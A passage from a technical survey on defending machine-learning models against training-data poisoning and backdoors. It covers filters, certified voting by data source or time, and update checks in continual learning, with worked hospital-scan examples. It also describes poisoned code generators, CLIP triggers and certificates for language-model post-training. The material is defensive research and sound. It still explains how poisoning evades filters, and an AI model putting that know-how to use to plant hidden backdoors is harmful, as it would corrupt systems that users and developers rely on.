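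Clustering will probably fail to isolate the poison at low doses, because k-means searches for the split that most reduces the squared distances within clusters. In the small case above, k-means isolates the poison because doing so reduces them by 5.75 per scan, whereas cutting the clean scans down the middle along any axis reduces them by about 0.64. If only 0.25% of the scans are poisoned and the distance stays the same, isolating them gives a reduction of just 0.30, and k-means will split the clean scans instead. In this example, the two reductions are equal when about half a percent of the scans are poisoned.

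### Filtering image-text data

All of these filters work class by class, but much modern training data has no classes. CLIP, a widely used type of encoder, trains on images paired with captions from the web and learns to give an image and its caption similar representations. With one kind of trigger, poisoning 0.01% of the pairs was enough to attack CLIP with a 100% success rate.

The filter in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) exploits the rarity of poisoned pairs. These pairs are close to each other and far from everything else. But at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a random batch of 1,024 pairs that contains one poisoned pair has a 90% chance of containing no others. The poisoned pair is then far from its nearest neighbours, which are close to each other.

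The filter measures this with a local outlier score. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from a point $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and let $N_k(q)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours. Then

$$\text{score}(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

An ordinary point scores about 1. A point scores 3 if its 16th-nearest neighbour is 6 units away and each of its neighbours has its own 16th-nearest neighbour 2 units away.

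In a test by Huang and colleagues, the filter took 15 minutes to process 2.3 million pairs from a public dataset on four A100 graphics processors. Two older detection methods took 4.1 and 11.2 hours on the same hardware. The 15 minutes do not include the training run that produces the representations. That run takes about 100 processor-hours, compared with one for the filter.

With an older type of image network, a poisoned pair scored higher than a clean one in at least 97% of comparisons, whatever the attack. With a newer type, the vision transformer, the figure dropped to 71% for a clean-label attack, although that attack succeeded only 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with the older network, then training any encoder on the filtered data. When they deleted the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and retrained, the attack success rate fell below 1% for most triggers, and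 average accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

Each of these filters depends on some assumption about the amount of poison:

| Filter | What the defender must assume | Poison in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral signatures | An upper limit for each class | 5% or 10% of one class |
| Robust covariance | The poisoned share of the class | About 0.3% to 20% of one class |
| Activation clustering | Less than half of any class, or less than a chosen limit | 10% to 33% of a class |
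| Local outliers | Little enough that a poisoned pair's neighbours are mostly clean | 0.01% to 10% of all pairs |

A wrong guess about the number of poisoned scans does harm whether it is too low or too high. Suppose the "healthy" class contains 250 poisoned scans. If the hospital operator allows for 100, the spectral filter deletes 150 scans and leaves at least 100 of the insider's in place. If the operator allows for 5,000, the filter deletes 7,500 scans, nearly all of them genuine.

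### Code models

Filters designed for image classifiers have worked less well on models that write or describe code. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that they needed several singular vectors for code, rather than only the top one. They also had to choose the representation carefully, because one that separated the poison cleanly in one type of network did not work in another.

*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) tested the spectral filter on a small model that completes Python code, with around 2% of the training data poisoned to make it suggest insecure code. For most attacks, discarding about 3% of the data caught 80% of the poison. For one attack, the filter had to discard 60% of the data (67% in the paper's detailed results) to catch as much, and only 3% of what it discarded was poisoned. This is barely better than deleting files at random,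 which would have to discard 80% of the data to remove 80% of the poison. Using more singular vectors did not noticeably help. However, that attack was weak, succeeding at most 23% of the time on the same model with a similar share of poisoned data.

Poison without a trigger is harder to detect. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025), the poisoned examples pair an ordinary description of a programming task with working but insecure code. Improta trained three code generators on 1,200 examples, with 0% to 20% of them poisoned, and measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. A perfect filter scores 1. The best scores were 0.34 for the spectral filter and 0.40 for activation clustering, both with 20% of the data poisoned. With no poison, the spectral filter flagged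 about 10% of the examples, and one version of activation clustering flagged 61%.

The spectral result comes from a test that was a little unfair to this kind of filter. The filter seems to have flagged a fixed quota of about 120 examples whatever the dose, so with 240 poisoned examples even a perfect ranking would have reached only 0.67. It also used representations from the part of the model that reads the task description, which the poison leaves unchanged, so there was probably little for it to find. But filtering is still harder for code generation than for classification, because there are no classes to compare examples within and insecure code can look much like secure code. If a tumour scan is labelled "healthy", the filter can compare it with other "healthy" scans, even if it has no trigger.

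Improta got better results from static analysis, in which a program checks code for known unsafe patterns without running it or using a model. With 5% of the data poisoned, static analysis caught 35 of 60 bad examples and wrongly flagged 80 good ones, so 30% of its flags were correct. With 20% poisoned, it caught 149 of 240 and wrongly flagged 38, so 80% were correct. The share of poison caught barely changed (58% and 62%), and the flags were more often correct mainly because there was more poison to find.

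*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that poisoned and clean images separate in a model's representations under a wide range of published attacks. But attacks designed to avoid this separation have defeated filters that rely on it, and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poison can survive data-level defences.

### What a good filter's flags are worth

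Rare poison causes the same problem for a hospital, even with a filter much better than Improta's. Of the 100,000 scans that the 20 hospitals contribute in a month, the insider has poisoned 250. Suppose that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,750. The share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.95\times 250}{0.95\times 250+0.01\times 99{,}750}=\frac{237.5}{1{,}235}\approx 19\%.$$

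Four out of five flagged scans are genuine. Improving the catch rate to 100% would hardly change this, but the false-flag rate makes an enormous difference:

| Clean scans wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10,213 | 2.3% |
| 1% | 1,235 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 337 | 70% |
| 0.01% | 247 | 96% |

In a month without an attack, the 1% filter would still produce 1,000 flags, all of them false. An operator who sees 1,235 flags might attribute the increase to a new scanner or a busy season. Counting flags by hospital would make the attack easier to spot, because the insider's hospital would have about 285 and each of the others about 50. With the same filter, 83% of the flags at the insider's hospital would be correct. Counting by hospital requires reliable records of where each scan came from.

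The 12 or 13 poisoned scans that the filter misses may be too few to create a backdoor. To get 250 past it in one month, the insider would have to plant 5,000, the hospital's entire monthly batch. Spreading the attack over several months would work better. An insider who plants 250 scans a month and isn't caught will have about 125 in the archive after ten months, although the filter would flag extra scans from the same hospital every month.

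Wrongly flagging clean examples matters less when data are plentiful. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, Huang and colleagues' 2.3 million pairs would include about 230 poisoned ones, so when they discarded 10% of the data, only about one discarded pair in a thousand was poisoned. They could tolerate losing so many clean pairs because web data contain a lot of junk. Many of the highest-scoring images were placeholders for pictures that were no longer available.

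### Rare but genuine cases

The 1% of clean scans that a filter flags are the unusual ones, not a random sample. Suppose the 20 hospitals together contribute 40 scans a month of a rare childhood lung disease, and the filter flags half of them. The overall false-flag rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points, but the model loses half of its already few examples of the disease. This loss would be hard to detect from average accuracy.

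A rare disease can get the same scores as poison. In the small case above, the poison raised the variance along its axis because it was a small group far from the rest. Examples of a rare disease that make up the same share of a class and lie just as far out have the same effect.

Tran and colleagues tested whether a varied class would confuse their filter by merging cats and dogs into a single class of pets. The filter still removed all but a handful of the poisoned images, which suggests that it misses little poison in a varied class. But they did not report which genuine pet images it deleted, and each species made up half of the class rather than a small minority. Chen and colleagues' most reliable check could be especially likely to wrongly flag genuine examples of rare diseases. A model trained without any examples of a disease will probably give them some other label, which the check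 treats as a sign of poison.

Huang and colleagues found a group of genuine images that was also dangerous. Pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, appeared 798 times in their unpoisoned dataset (about 0.03% of the data) and received some of the highest scores. Nobody seems to have planted them, yet a pattern recovered from a model trained on the data worked as a trigger on 92% of test images, and a similar pattern worked on 99% in a publicly released model. Deleting most of the copies would make sense, but 798 scans of different patients with the same rare disease would be valuable.

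A hospital is therefore usually better off having someone review the flagged scans than deleting them automatically. At three minutes each, 1,235 scans take about 62 hours a month. A radiologist who reads them without seeing the recorded diagnosis should notice most of the tumours that the insider labelled "healthy", and can keep scans that show rare diseases. At radiologists' usual rate of disagreement, the reviewer will also disagree with the recorded diagnosis on about 40 of the 1,000 or so genuine scans. The review would not catch clean-label poison, so it can't replace tests of the finished model. The operator can also calculate the share of scans flagged for each diagnosis, age group and make of scanner, and have a specialist check any group with an unusually high share before deleting scans from it.

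## Training methods that limit what poison can do

Filters and reviewers can miss poison, and the operator cannot be sure how much they missed. Another kind of defence leaves the poison in the data and limits its effect. It produces a certificate, which is a proof that no attack using up to a stated amount of poison can change a given prediction. The operator therefore doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

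A certificate shows only that poison within the limit did not change a prediction, and the prediction may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a system both gets right and can certify against a given amount of poison.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate parts, trained one model on each part and had the models vote. Each item belongs to only one part, so adding or removing an item can change at most one vote. Altering an item counts as a removal plus an addition, so it can change two. The proof assumes that a single poisoned item gives the attacker full control of the model trained on its part.

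Suppose the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$. The attacker's best move is to turn a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The answer therefore survives

$$m=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

corrupted models, where $t$ is 0 if a tie goes to the original answer and 1 if it does not.

In the hospital example, the operator could train one model on each hospital's scans. If 14 of the 20 models find a tumour in a patient's scan and 6 do not, three corrupted hospitals can reduce the vote to 11–9, a fourth can make it 10–10, and a fifth can reverse the result. The operator has to fix the tie rule in advance, because after an attack it may not know the original answer. If ties always go to "tumour", a 14–6 vote for "tumour" survives four corrupted hospitals and a 14–6 vote for "healthy" survives three.

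The proof holds even if the data are already poisoned. If the vote is 14–6 and at most three hospitals are corrupt, clean training would have given the same answer by at least 11–9. The proof also covers a scan that contains a trigger, since it applies to the votes on that particular scan. But the operator can't know in advance how large the lead will be on the next scan with a trigger.

The proof requires that each item be assigned to a part without regard to the other items, because otherwise an attacker could move clean items between parts by adding poison. It also requires training to be repeatable, so the random seed and the order of the examples must be fixed.

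### The cost in accuracy

Each hospital's model learns from a twentieth of the data. With an archive of a million scans, that is 50,000 scans, and perhaps 20 of the 400 cases of the rare childhood lung disease. The models will probably disagree most on rare diseases, so the certificates will be weakest there.

Levine and Feizi's results show how much the method can reduce accuracy. The last column of the table gives the amount of poison at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

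| Task and type of attack | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, any additions or removals | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits, any additions or removals | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, any additions or removals | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, any additions or removals | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
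| CIFAR-10, changed labels only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, changed labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

Voting recovers much of the accuracy that the single models lose, and nearly all of it on digits, an easy task. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary classifiers get well over 90% right, the vote reaches only 70%, and the guarantee covers changes to only nine of the 50,000 training images. The targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 described earlier sometimes worked with 50 poisoned images. With $k$ parts, the certificate can never exceed about $k/2$ changes. Using more parts raises this limit, but it also makes each model less accurate and the votes more divided. Going from 50 parts to 250 reduced the number of changes tolerated from nine to five.

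The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn good representations from all the images without using their labels. Only the labels need to be split among the models.

It may be impossible to do much better than voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get a prediction right, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If the hospitals' task needs 10,000 scans, an archive of a million could tolerate on the order of a hundred poisoned scans. Voting would reach that limit, to within a constant factor, if the most data-efficient learner were trained on each part of the data. The conjecture is unproven, but it explains why the guarantees are so much better for digits than for photographs.

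### Splitting by hospital or at random

How the data is split matters a great deal when one insider controls many records. Suppose the insider plants 250 scans and the operator divides the archive at random into 20 parts. Each part will almost certainly contain planted scans, about 12 on average. A 14–6 vote is certified against only three added scans, so the certificate is useless against this attack. Twelve scans may well be too few to create a backdoor in any of the models, but the certificate can't be based on that possibility.

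A random split into 1,000 parts could certify an answer against 250 added scans if at least 751 of the 1,000 models agreed on it. But each model would learn from only 1,000 scans, about ten of which would show an early tumour. If the operator split the scans by hospital instead, the insider would control one vote out of 20 whether they planted 250 scans or 5,000, and each model would have about 500 early tumours to learn from.

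*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to federated learning. One malicious participant can poison any number of their own examples, so a guarantee that covers a fixed number of poisoned examples is not enough. The method instead assigns participants to groups by user ID, trains a model for each group, and applies the formula above to participants rather than examples. With 1,000 participants in 500 groups, certified accuracy on handwritten digits was 81% even if 100 participants were malicious. An earlier version of the method, in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), reached 88% with 20 malicious participants.

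Groups can also overlap. If the operator trained one model on each pair of hospitals, there would be 190 models, each with twice as much data. But each hospital would then influence 10% of the votes instead of 5%. A prediction would need 79% of the votes to withstand three corrupted hospitals, compared with 70% when each hospital has its own model. Overlapping groups are therefore worth using only if the extra data make the models agree more often.

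Splitting by hospital gives little protection against an attacker who can reach many hospitals. Someone who plants one scan at each of 11 hospitals could, in the worst case, control a majority. The labelling contractor or the maker of a scanner that most of the hospitals use might be able to do this. Fake accounts cause a similar problem if the operator splits the doctors' corrections by login.

The hospitals' data must also stay independent, because training on the shared model's answers would let poison from one hospital spread to the others. The downloaded encoder is an even bigger exception. If all 20 models use it, a backdoor in it can change all 20 votes at once, and no certificate based on the hospitals' scans covers that.

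### Limiting the attacker's time instead of the amount

Assuming a limit on the number of poisoned examples is of little use if an attacker can easily add more. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead assumes limits on the attack's earliness and duration. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is the time between the first poisoned item and the last. Within those limits, the attacker may add or remove any amount of data.

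Their method trains a new model each month on recent data and takes a vote among the latest models. If an attack began at most $\tau$ months ago, it can affect only the last $\tau$ models. If each of the latest 24 models was trained on a single month of data and all of them agree, their answer survives any attack that began in the last 11 months, because at least 13 models are older than the attack. It also survives any attack that lasted up to 11 months, whenever it began. If each model were trained on three months of data, an attack lasting $\tau$ months could affect $\tau+2$ models, and the tolerated duration would fall to nine months.

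The guarantee depends on correct dates. An insider can write a false date on a scan, so the operator should use the date it received the scan. An insider who keeps planting scans for two years could corrupt all 24 models. If the data were split by hospital instead, that insider would still control only one vote.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models sorted into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. Voting among 24 monthly models lowered accuracy only slightly. For a sizable share of the headlines that a model could get right, the method certified the answers against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The duration limits are lower because the attacker can choose the most damaging period, whereas an attack limited by how early it began can affect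 only the most recent months.

News is a favourable case for this method because old headlines are of little use. Overall accuracy fell slightly, to 53.15%, when the training data covered 12 months instead of one. But accuracy on travel headlines rose from 52% to 62%. The travel result is probably a better guide to medicine, since tumours don't change from month to month as news does. A hospital model trained on only one month of scans would probably lose more accuracy than the overall news results suggest.

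An operator that already trains a new model every month needs little extra training, because it can keep the old models for the vote.

### Attackers who watch a model as it updates

Voting guarantees cover an attacker who watches the system and adapts, because they allow any change to the corrupted parts. They don't apply to a single model that updates after every example, since it has no separate parts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) certifies an upper limit on such a model's long-run average loss. It assumes that each new example has a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of being poisoned, and that the attacker can see everything the model has learned but must choose poisoned examples from a limited set.

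Let $\theta$ be the model's current weights, $\theta'$ its weights after the next update and $\ell(\theta)$ the loss that the attacker wants to increase. The proof uses an auxiliary function $\lambda$ that assigns a number to every possible setting of the weights. Suppose that, whatever the attacker does,

$$\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)\le c .$$

Adding this up over many updates cancels every $\lambda$ term except the first and last, so the average loss can't stay above $c$ in the long run. The difficulty is finding a $\lambda$ that makes $c$ small.

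A simple case is a program that keeps a running average of a measurement whose true mean is 0. At each step, the average moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the new value. The attacker supplies 2% of the values, can make each at most 10, and wants to push the average up, so $\ell(\theta)=\theta$. With $\lambda(\theta)=\theta/\eta$, the left side of the inequality equals 0.02 times the attacker's value, which is at most 0.2. The certificate is therefore 0.2, regardless of when the attacker sends the large values.

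Bose and colleagues found usable limits for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They tested the classifiers on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% of examples poisoned, and the losses under three kinds of attack stayed below the certified limits. The limits apply to loss rather than accuracy, so they don't translate directly into a number of missed tumours. The attacker in these tests tried to raise the loss on ordinary inputs, so the results don't rule out a backdoor. The fixed probability is also a strong assumption, because a real attacker could send many examples at once. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies related limits for models that learn one task after another, which the next section covers.

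### Bounding the weights of a single model

In the toy spam filter, $N$ poisoned emails could raise the trigger's weight by at most $N\eta/B$. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of calculation to small neural networks. The method limits how far any one example can push each weight, then computes the lowest and highest values each weight could have after every training step. If every model within those ranges gives the same answer, the answer is certified.

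This needs only one model, but the ranges widen quickly. A poisoned example changes the weights, which changes how the model responds to clean examples at the next step, and the calculation has to allow for the worst case at every step. More weights and higher learning rates widen the ranges further. Against changed labels on handwritten digits, the method took a few seconds and a vote among 3,000 models took about 20 hours, but voting gave stronger guarantees in every test. Sosnin and colleagues also certified a small network that separates normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, which shows that the method can handle simple medical images.

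### What the safety–efficacy result proves

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) concludes that no defence can eliminate poisoning without making a model less able to fit its data. But the proof covers only one defence, a penalty on how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input. It also applies only to kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples and can describe extremely wide neural networks.

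The model's capacity to fit data, measured in effective degrees of freedom, is

$$\mathrm{df}(\kappa)=\mathrm{tr}\!\left[K(K+\lambda I+\kappa G)^{-1}\right],$$

where $K$ contains the similarities between training examples, $\lambda$ is the usual penalty on complexity, $G$ measures sensitivity to the input and $\kappa$ is the strength of the defence. Granziol proves that this capacity falls as $\kappa$ rises. If $K$ and $G$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the capacity is 0.91 without the defence and 0.48 at $\kappa=1$. This makes sense, because a model that reacts less to a few changed pixels will react less to a trigger, but perhaps also less to a very small tumour.

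Granziol also trained deep image classifiers with 2% of the images poisoned:

| Strength of the defence | Accuracy, 90 passes through the data | Attack success | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Longer training makes the models more accurate but also helps the attack. At the strongest setting, longer training adds four points of accuracy but removes nearly all the protection, which gives almost exactly the same results as the medium setting after 90 passes. These experiments are evidence of a trade-off for this defence. They don't prove that every defence has the same trade-off, and the theorem doesn't apply to voting.

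### Why large language models remain out of reach

Certifying a pretrained language model against 250 added documents by voting would require splitting its training data into at least 500 parts and training a separate model on each. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, each part would contain 520 million tokens. At the same ratio of data to model size, that is enough for only 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion, so each of the 500 models would be very weak. The developer also has no obvious way to split web data by author, as the operator can split scans by hospital, because one attacker can post under many names on many sites.

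Generating text adds a further difficulty, because changing one token changes the context for all later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives the first certificates for this case, but only for poison in post-training data. It distinguishes stability (no token changes) from validity (the model doesn't produce a particular harmful output). Validity can be easier to guarantee. Suppose 10 of 20 models vote to look up an account, 8 to list its payments and 2 to transfer money. An attacker needs to change only two votes to make "list" win outright, but six to make "transfer" win.

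In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For half of the test requests, an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples (0.5%) to make the system call a different tool. But the system chose the right tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning, so many of the certified answers were wrong. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but would require much more hardware.

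Guarantees for longer text were weaker. Plain voting among 20 models trained on human preferences between answers could certify only about the first six tokens against one poisoned example, and on average less than one token against nine poisoned examples. Voting with a run-off could certify about eight tokens against one poisoned example.

Voting can still help when the certificate no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference examples, far more than the guarantee covers. Voting reduced the attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7% in the case where a single model was most vulnerable, probably because the attacker's text appears only if it wins the vote at each token.

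All of these models started from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor from pretraining could be in every one of them. The guarantee assumes those weights are clean.

### Where the guarantees are usable now

The most practical case is an attacker who can change only labels, like the bribed worker at the labelling contractor. The operator can train one encoder on all the scans without their labels, then split the labelled examples among many small classifiers. On CIFAR-10, this kept accuracy at 89% and tolerated 392 changed labels, or 0.8% of the total. The guarantee fails if the attacker can also alter scans, or if the operator downloads and uses a poisoned encoder.

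Voting by source is also practical when there are many independent sources, each with enough data to train a reasonable model. This may be the case for small fraud or spam classifiers, or for a large group of hospitals. A group of 20 hospitals can give only modest guarantees, but narrow votes at least show which scans a radiologist should check.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many training labels someone would have to change to reverse a single decision by a linear classifier, such as a refused loan. Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so it is probably infeasible for large datasets, but a lower limit can be computed by splitting the data, finding the number for each part and adding up the results. The sum is a lower limit because any set of changes that reverses the decision for the whole dataset must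 include enough changes in each part to reverse it there too. In one dataset of several thousand handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough for some linear classifier to classify a particular 0 as a 4. When the number is that small, an auditor can check those labels by hand.

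## Accepting or refusing updates in a system that keeps learning

The hospitals contribute 100,000 new scans every month, and the operator has to decide each time whether to release a model trained on them. Monthly updates give an attacker twelve attempts a year. An insider who plants scans in March can see how the April model behaves and adjust the next batch. If the operator has deleted the old scans because of privacy rules or storage costs, it can't retrain from a clean start. Scans from a new scanner or of a new disease can also look poisoned because they differ from last year's, and an operator who refuses everything unfamiliar ends up with an outdated model.

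*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that existing backdoors faded as a model went on learning, because later training changed the weights they relied on. It also presents two attacks that last and that evaded two existing defences. One hides the backdoor in the parts of the network that change least. The other alters the calculation of the loss, so it isn't purely data poisoning. An insider who contributes every month may not need a lasting backdoor, since they can renew an ordinary one.

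### One poisoned batch

Researchers in continual learning call each new batch of data a task. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied models that stored no images from earlier tasks. The attacker could alter the data for only one task and knew nothing about the model or the other data. The attacker kept the correct labels but applied a standard distortion, such as blur, to the images.

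In one experiment, a model learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each, and the attacker distorted every image of one class in the third task. The model could then tell that task's two classes apart by the distortion instead of by what the images showed. The table compares accuracy at the end of training with that of a model trained on all ten classes at once.

| Test images from | All at once, clean | All at once, poisoned | In sequence, clean | In sequence, poisoned |
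| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The poisoned task | 93.6% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 41.9% |
| Earlier tasks | 93.4% | 93.8% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Later tasks | 92.4% | 92.7% | 63.9% | 50.2% |

When the model trained on everything together, the damage stayed within the poisoned classes. When it trained in sequence, the damage spread to classes the attacker never touched, because the model had no clean images of them to train on at the same time. With a second training method, accuracy on later tasks did not fall at all, but that method's overall accuracy was only 18% without poison, so the comparison is weak evidence.

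Making a model harder to change didn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, making the penalty on change ten times stronger reduced the relative loss of accuracy on later tasks from 12.6% to 7.4%, but raised it on earlier tasks from 3.1% to 7.1%.

The attack needs a large share of the batch. On CIFAR-100, it worked well when the attacker distorted every image in half of a task's classes, and much less well when they distorted 80% of those images. An insider who supplies 5% of a monthly batch can't distort that many images. But if the operator updated the model on one hospital's scans at a time, the insider would control an entire task, so each update should mix scans from all the hospitals.

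Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the weights before each task and restoring them if the task seems poisoned. Their detector measures how much training on the task changes the network's representations of it, and compares this with the change for an early task assumed to be clean. When attacks distorted the whole task, it caught 80% of them and judged 92.3% of all tasks correctly. When attacks distorted half the classes, it caught 60% and judged 86.2% of all tasks correctly. A detector that never raised an alarm would have judged 92% correctly, because 92% of the test tasks were clean. The figures imply that about half of the alarms were false in the first case and about 70% in the second.

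### Which attacks a cautious update rule can survive

Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan ask in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* when a model can still learn the truth although someone keeps tampering with its data. They study methods that penalise each update for moving away from the previous model:

$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\left\{L_t(w)+\tfrac12\lVert w-w_{t-1}\rVert_{H_t}^2\right\}.$$

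Here $w_{t-1}$ is the vector of previous weights, $L_t$ is the loss on the new batch, and the matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps each weight near its previous value. An infinite penalty amounts to refusing the update.

The theory describes an attack by its frequency, its size and whether it includes a systematic shift. A frequent attack poisons a constant share of all updates, while an infrequent one poisons at most a fixed number, however long the system runs. The size is unbounded if the poison allowed per attack grows at least in proportion to the number of updates. A shifted attack pushes the data in some direction on average, while a non-shifted one adds noise that averages to zero. For a given kind of attack, the theory either guarantees that the model's error converges to the lowest possible value or offers no such guarantee.

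| Frequency | Size | Shift | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No general guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No general guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Converges if the operator checks consecutive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Converges, and faster with a suitable penalty |

The proof of the first row needs only a model that learns a single number. Let the true value be 0, let $b_t$ be the value that batch $t$ suggests, and let $c$ be the share of the old value that the model keeps, so that $w_t=c\,w_{t-1}+(1-c)\,b_t$. If the attacker shifts every batch by $\Delta$, then on average

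$$w_t-\Delta=c\,(w_{t-1}-\Delta).$$

Each update moves the model closer to the attacker's value $\Delta$, and the model converges to it. Setting $c=1$ would prevent this, but any error in the model's starting value would then remain. Varying $c$ over time doesn't help, because any schedule that removes the effect of a wrong starting value also lets the model approach $\Delta$.

Noise that doesn't shift the mean is easier to handle because it averages out. But averaging $T$ batches reduces its variance by at most a factor of $T$, so the error never disappears if the attacker can add noise whose variance grows in proportion to $T$. When the noise is bounded, the remaining task is to speed up convergence, which Hu and Duan do by adjusting the penalty in the directions where noise would do the most damage.

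When every batch carries the same shift, no method can recover the true value from the batches alone, with or without a penalty. But the proof behind this negative result uses an attacker who poisons every batch, so it doesn't show that someone who poisons a third of them must succeed. It also leaves out evidence that a real operator has, because nineteen other hospitals contribute to each batch and biopsies confirm some of the diagnoses.

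### Checking consecutive updates

An obvious check is to refuse any update that moves the weights a long way. This fails after a successful attack, because a clean batch that corrects a corrupted model also moves it a long way. Hu and Duan solve this by comparing the last two updates in a way that cancels everything before them. In the one-number model, their score reduces to

$$(w_t-w_{t-1})-c\,(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})=(1-c)(b_t-b_{t-1}).$$

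The right-hand side contains only the two latest batches. Suppose an old attack has left the model at 8, the true value is 0, and the model keeps half of its old value at each update. Two clean batches move it to 4 and then to 2. The first move, −4, would look suspicious on its own, but the score after the second move is $-2-0.5\times(-4)=0$. If the next batch is poisoned and has a value of 8, the model moves up to 5, and the score is $3-0.5\times(-2)=4$.

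For a network, matrices replace $c$, and the operator must estimate the curvature of the loss around each solution. For a million weights, the exact matrices would contain about 3 trillion numbers, but an approximation needs only a few million. The check raises an alarm when the score is well above its recent average. The score doesn't show which of the two batches caused the jump, so the operator discards both updates and restores the model from before them.

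In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hu and Duan divided the data into 100 tasks and poisoned ten at random. The check detected all ten attacks. On CIFAR-100, discarding the flagged updates kept accuracy close to that of an unattacked model. Accuracy alone gave little warning of the attacks there. It stayed fairly steady, probably because the model used a pretrained encoder and updated only its last layer.

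With $K$ poisoned batches among $T$, the guaranteed upper bound on the error is proportional to $K^2/T$. This holds when the model is linear, the attacker changes only labels, and the world doesn't change. It also requires that a constant share of the batches carry information about every direction in the data. A backdoor trigger that never appears in clean data breaks that requirement, so the guarantee covers general damage but not backdoors that use such a trigger.

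### An insider who poisons once, and one who never stops

Suppose the single number is the smallest size at which the shared model reports a spot on the lung. The insider wants to raise it, and their scans raise the value estimated from a monthly batch by 1 mm. The model keeps 90% of its old value at each update.

An insider who does this in only one month moves the model by 0.1 mm, and about 0.03 mm of that shift remains a year later. The consecutive check would probably catch even this single shift if 1 mm is large compared with the normal variation between batches. The theory is reassuring for infrequent poisoning like this.

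An insider who does it every month also moves the model by 0.1 mm at first, but the error reaches 0.72 mm after a year and 0.92 mm after two. The score jumps in the first month and then returns to normal, because each batch is consistent with the one before. If the operator misses that jump, the next one comes when the insider stops, and the check would then discard the first clean batch and restore a poisoned model. An insider who increases the shift by 0.05 mm a month would never cause a noticeable jump.

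So the check can't be the only defence against someone with permanent access. Capping each contributor's share doesn't restore the guarantee either, but it limits the shift and therefore the error the model settles at. Bose and colleagues set limits of this kind with their online certificates, which they also applied to a simple model of how helpful users find an answer.

### Poison spread over several training stages

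A language model's developer faces a similar decision between the stages of post-training. The model usually trains first on example conversations, then on human preferences between pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on those preferences. In the other common approach, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then uses the PPO algorithm to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

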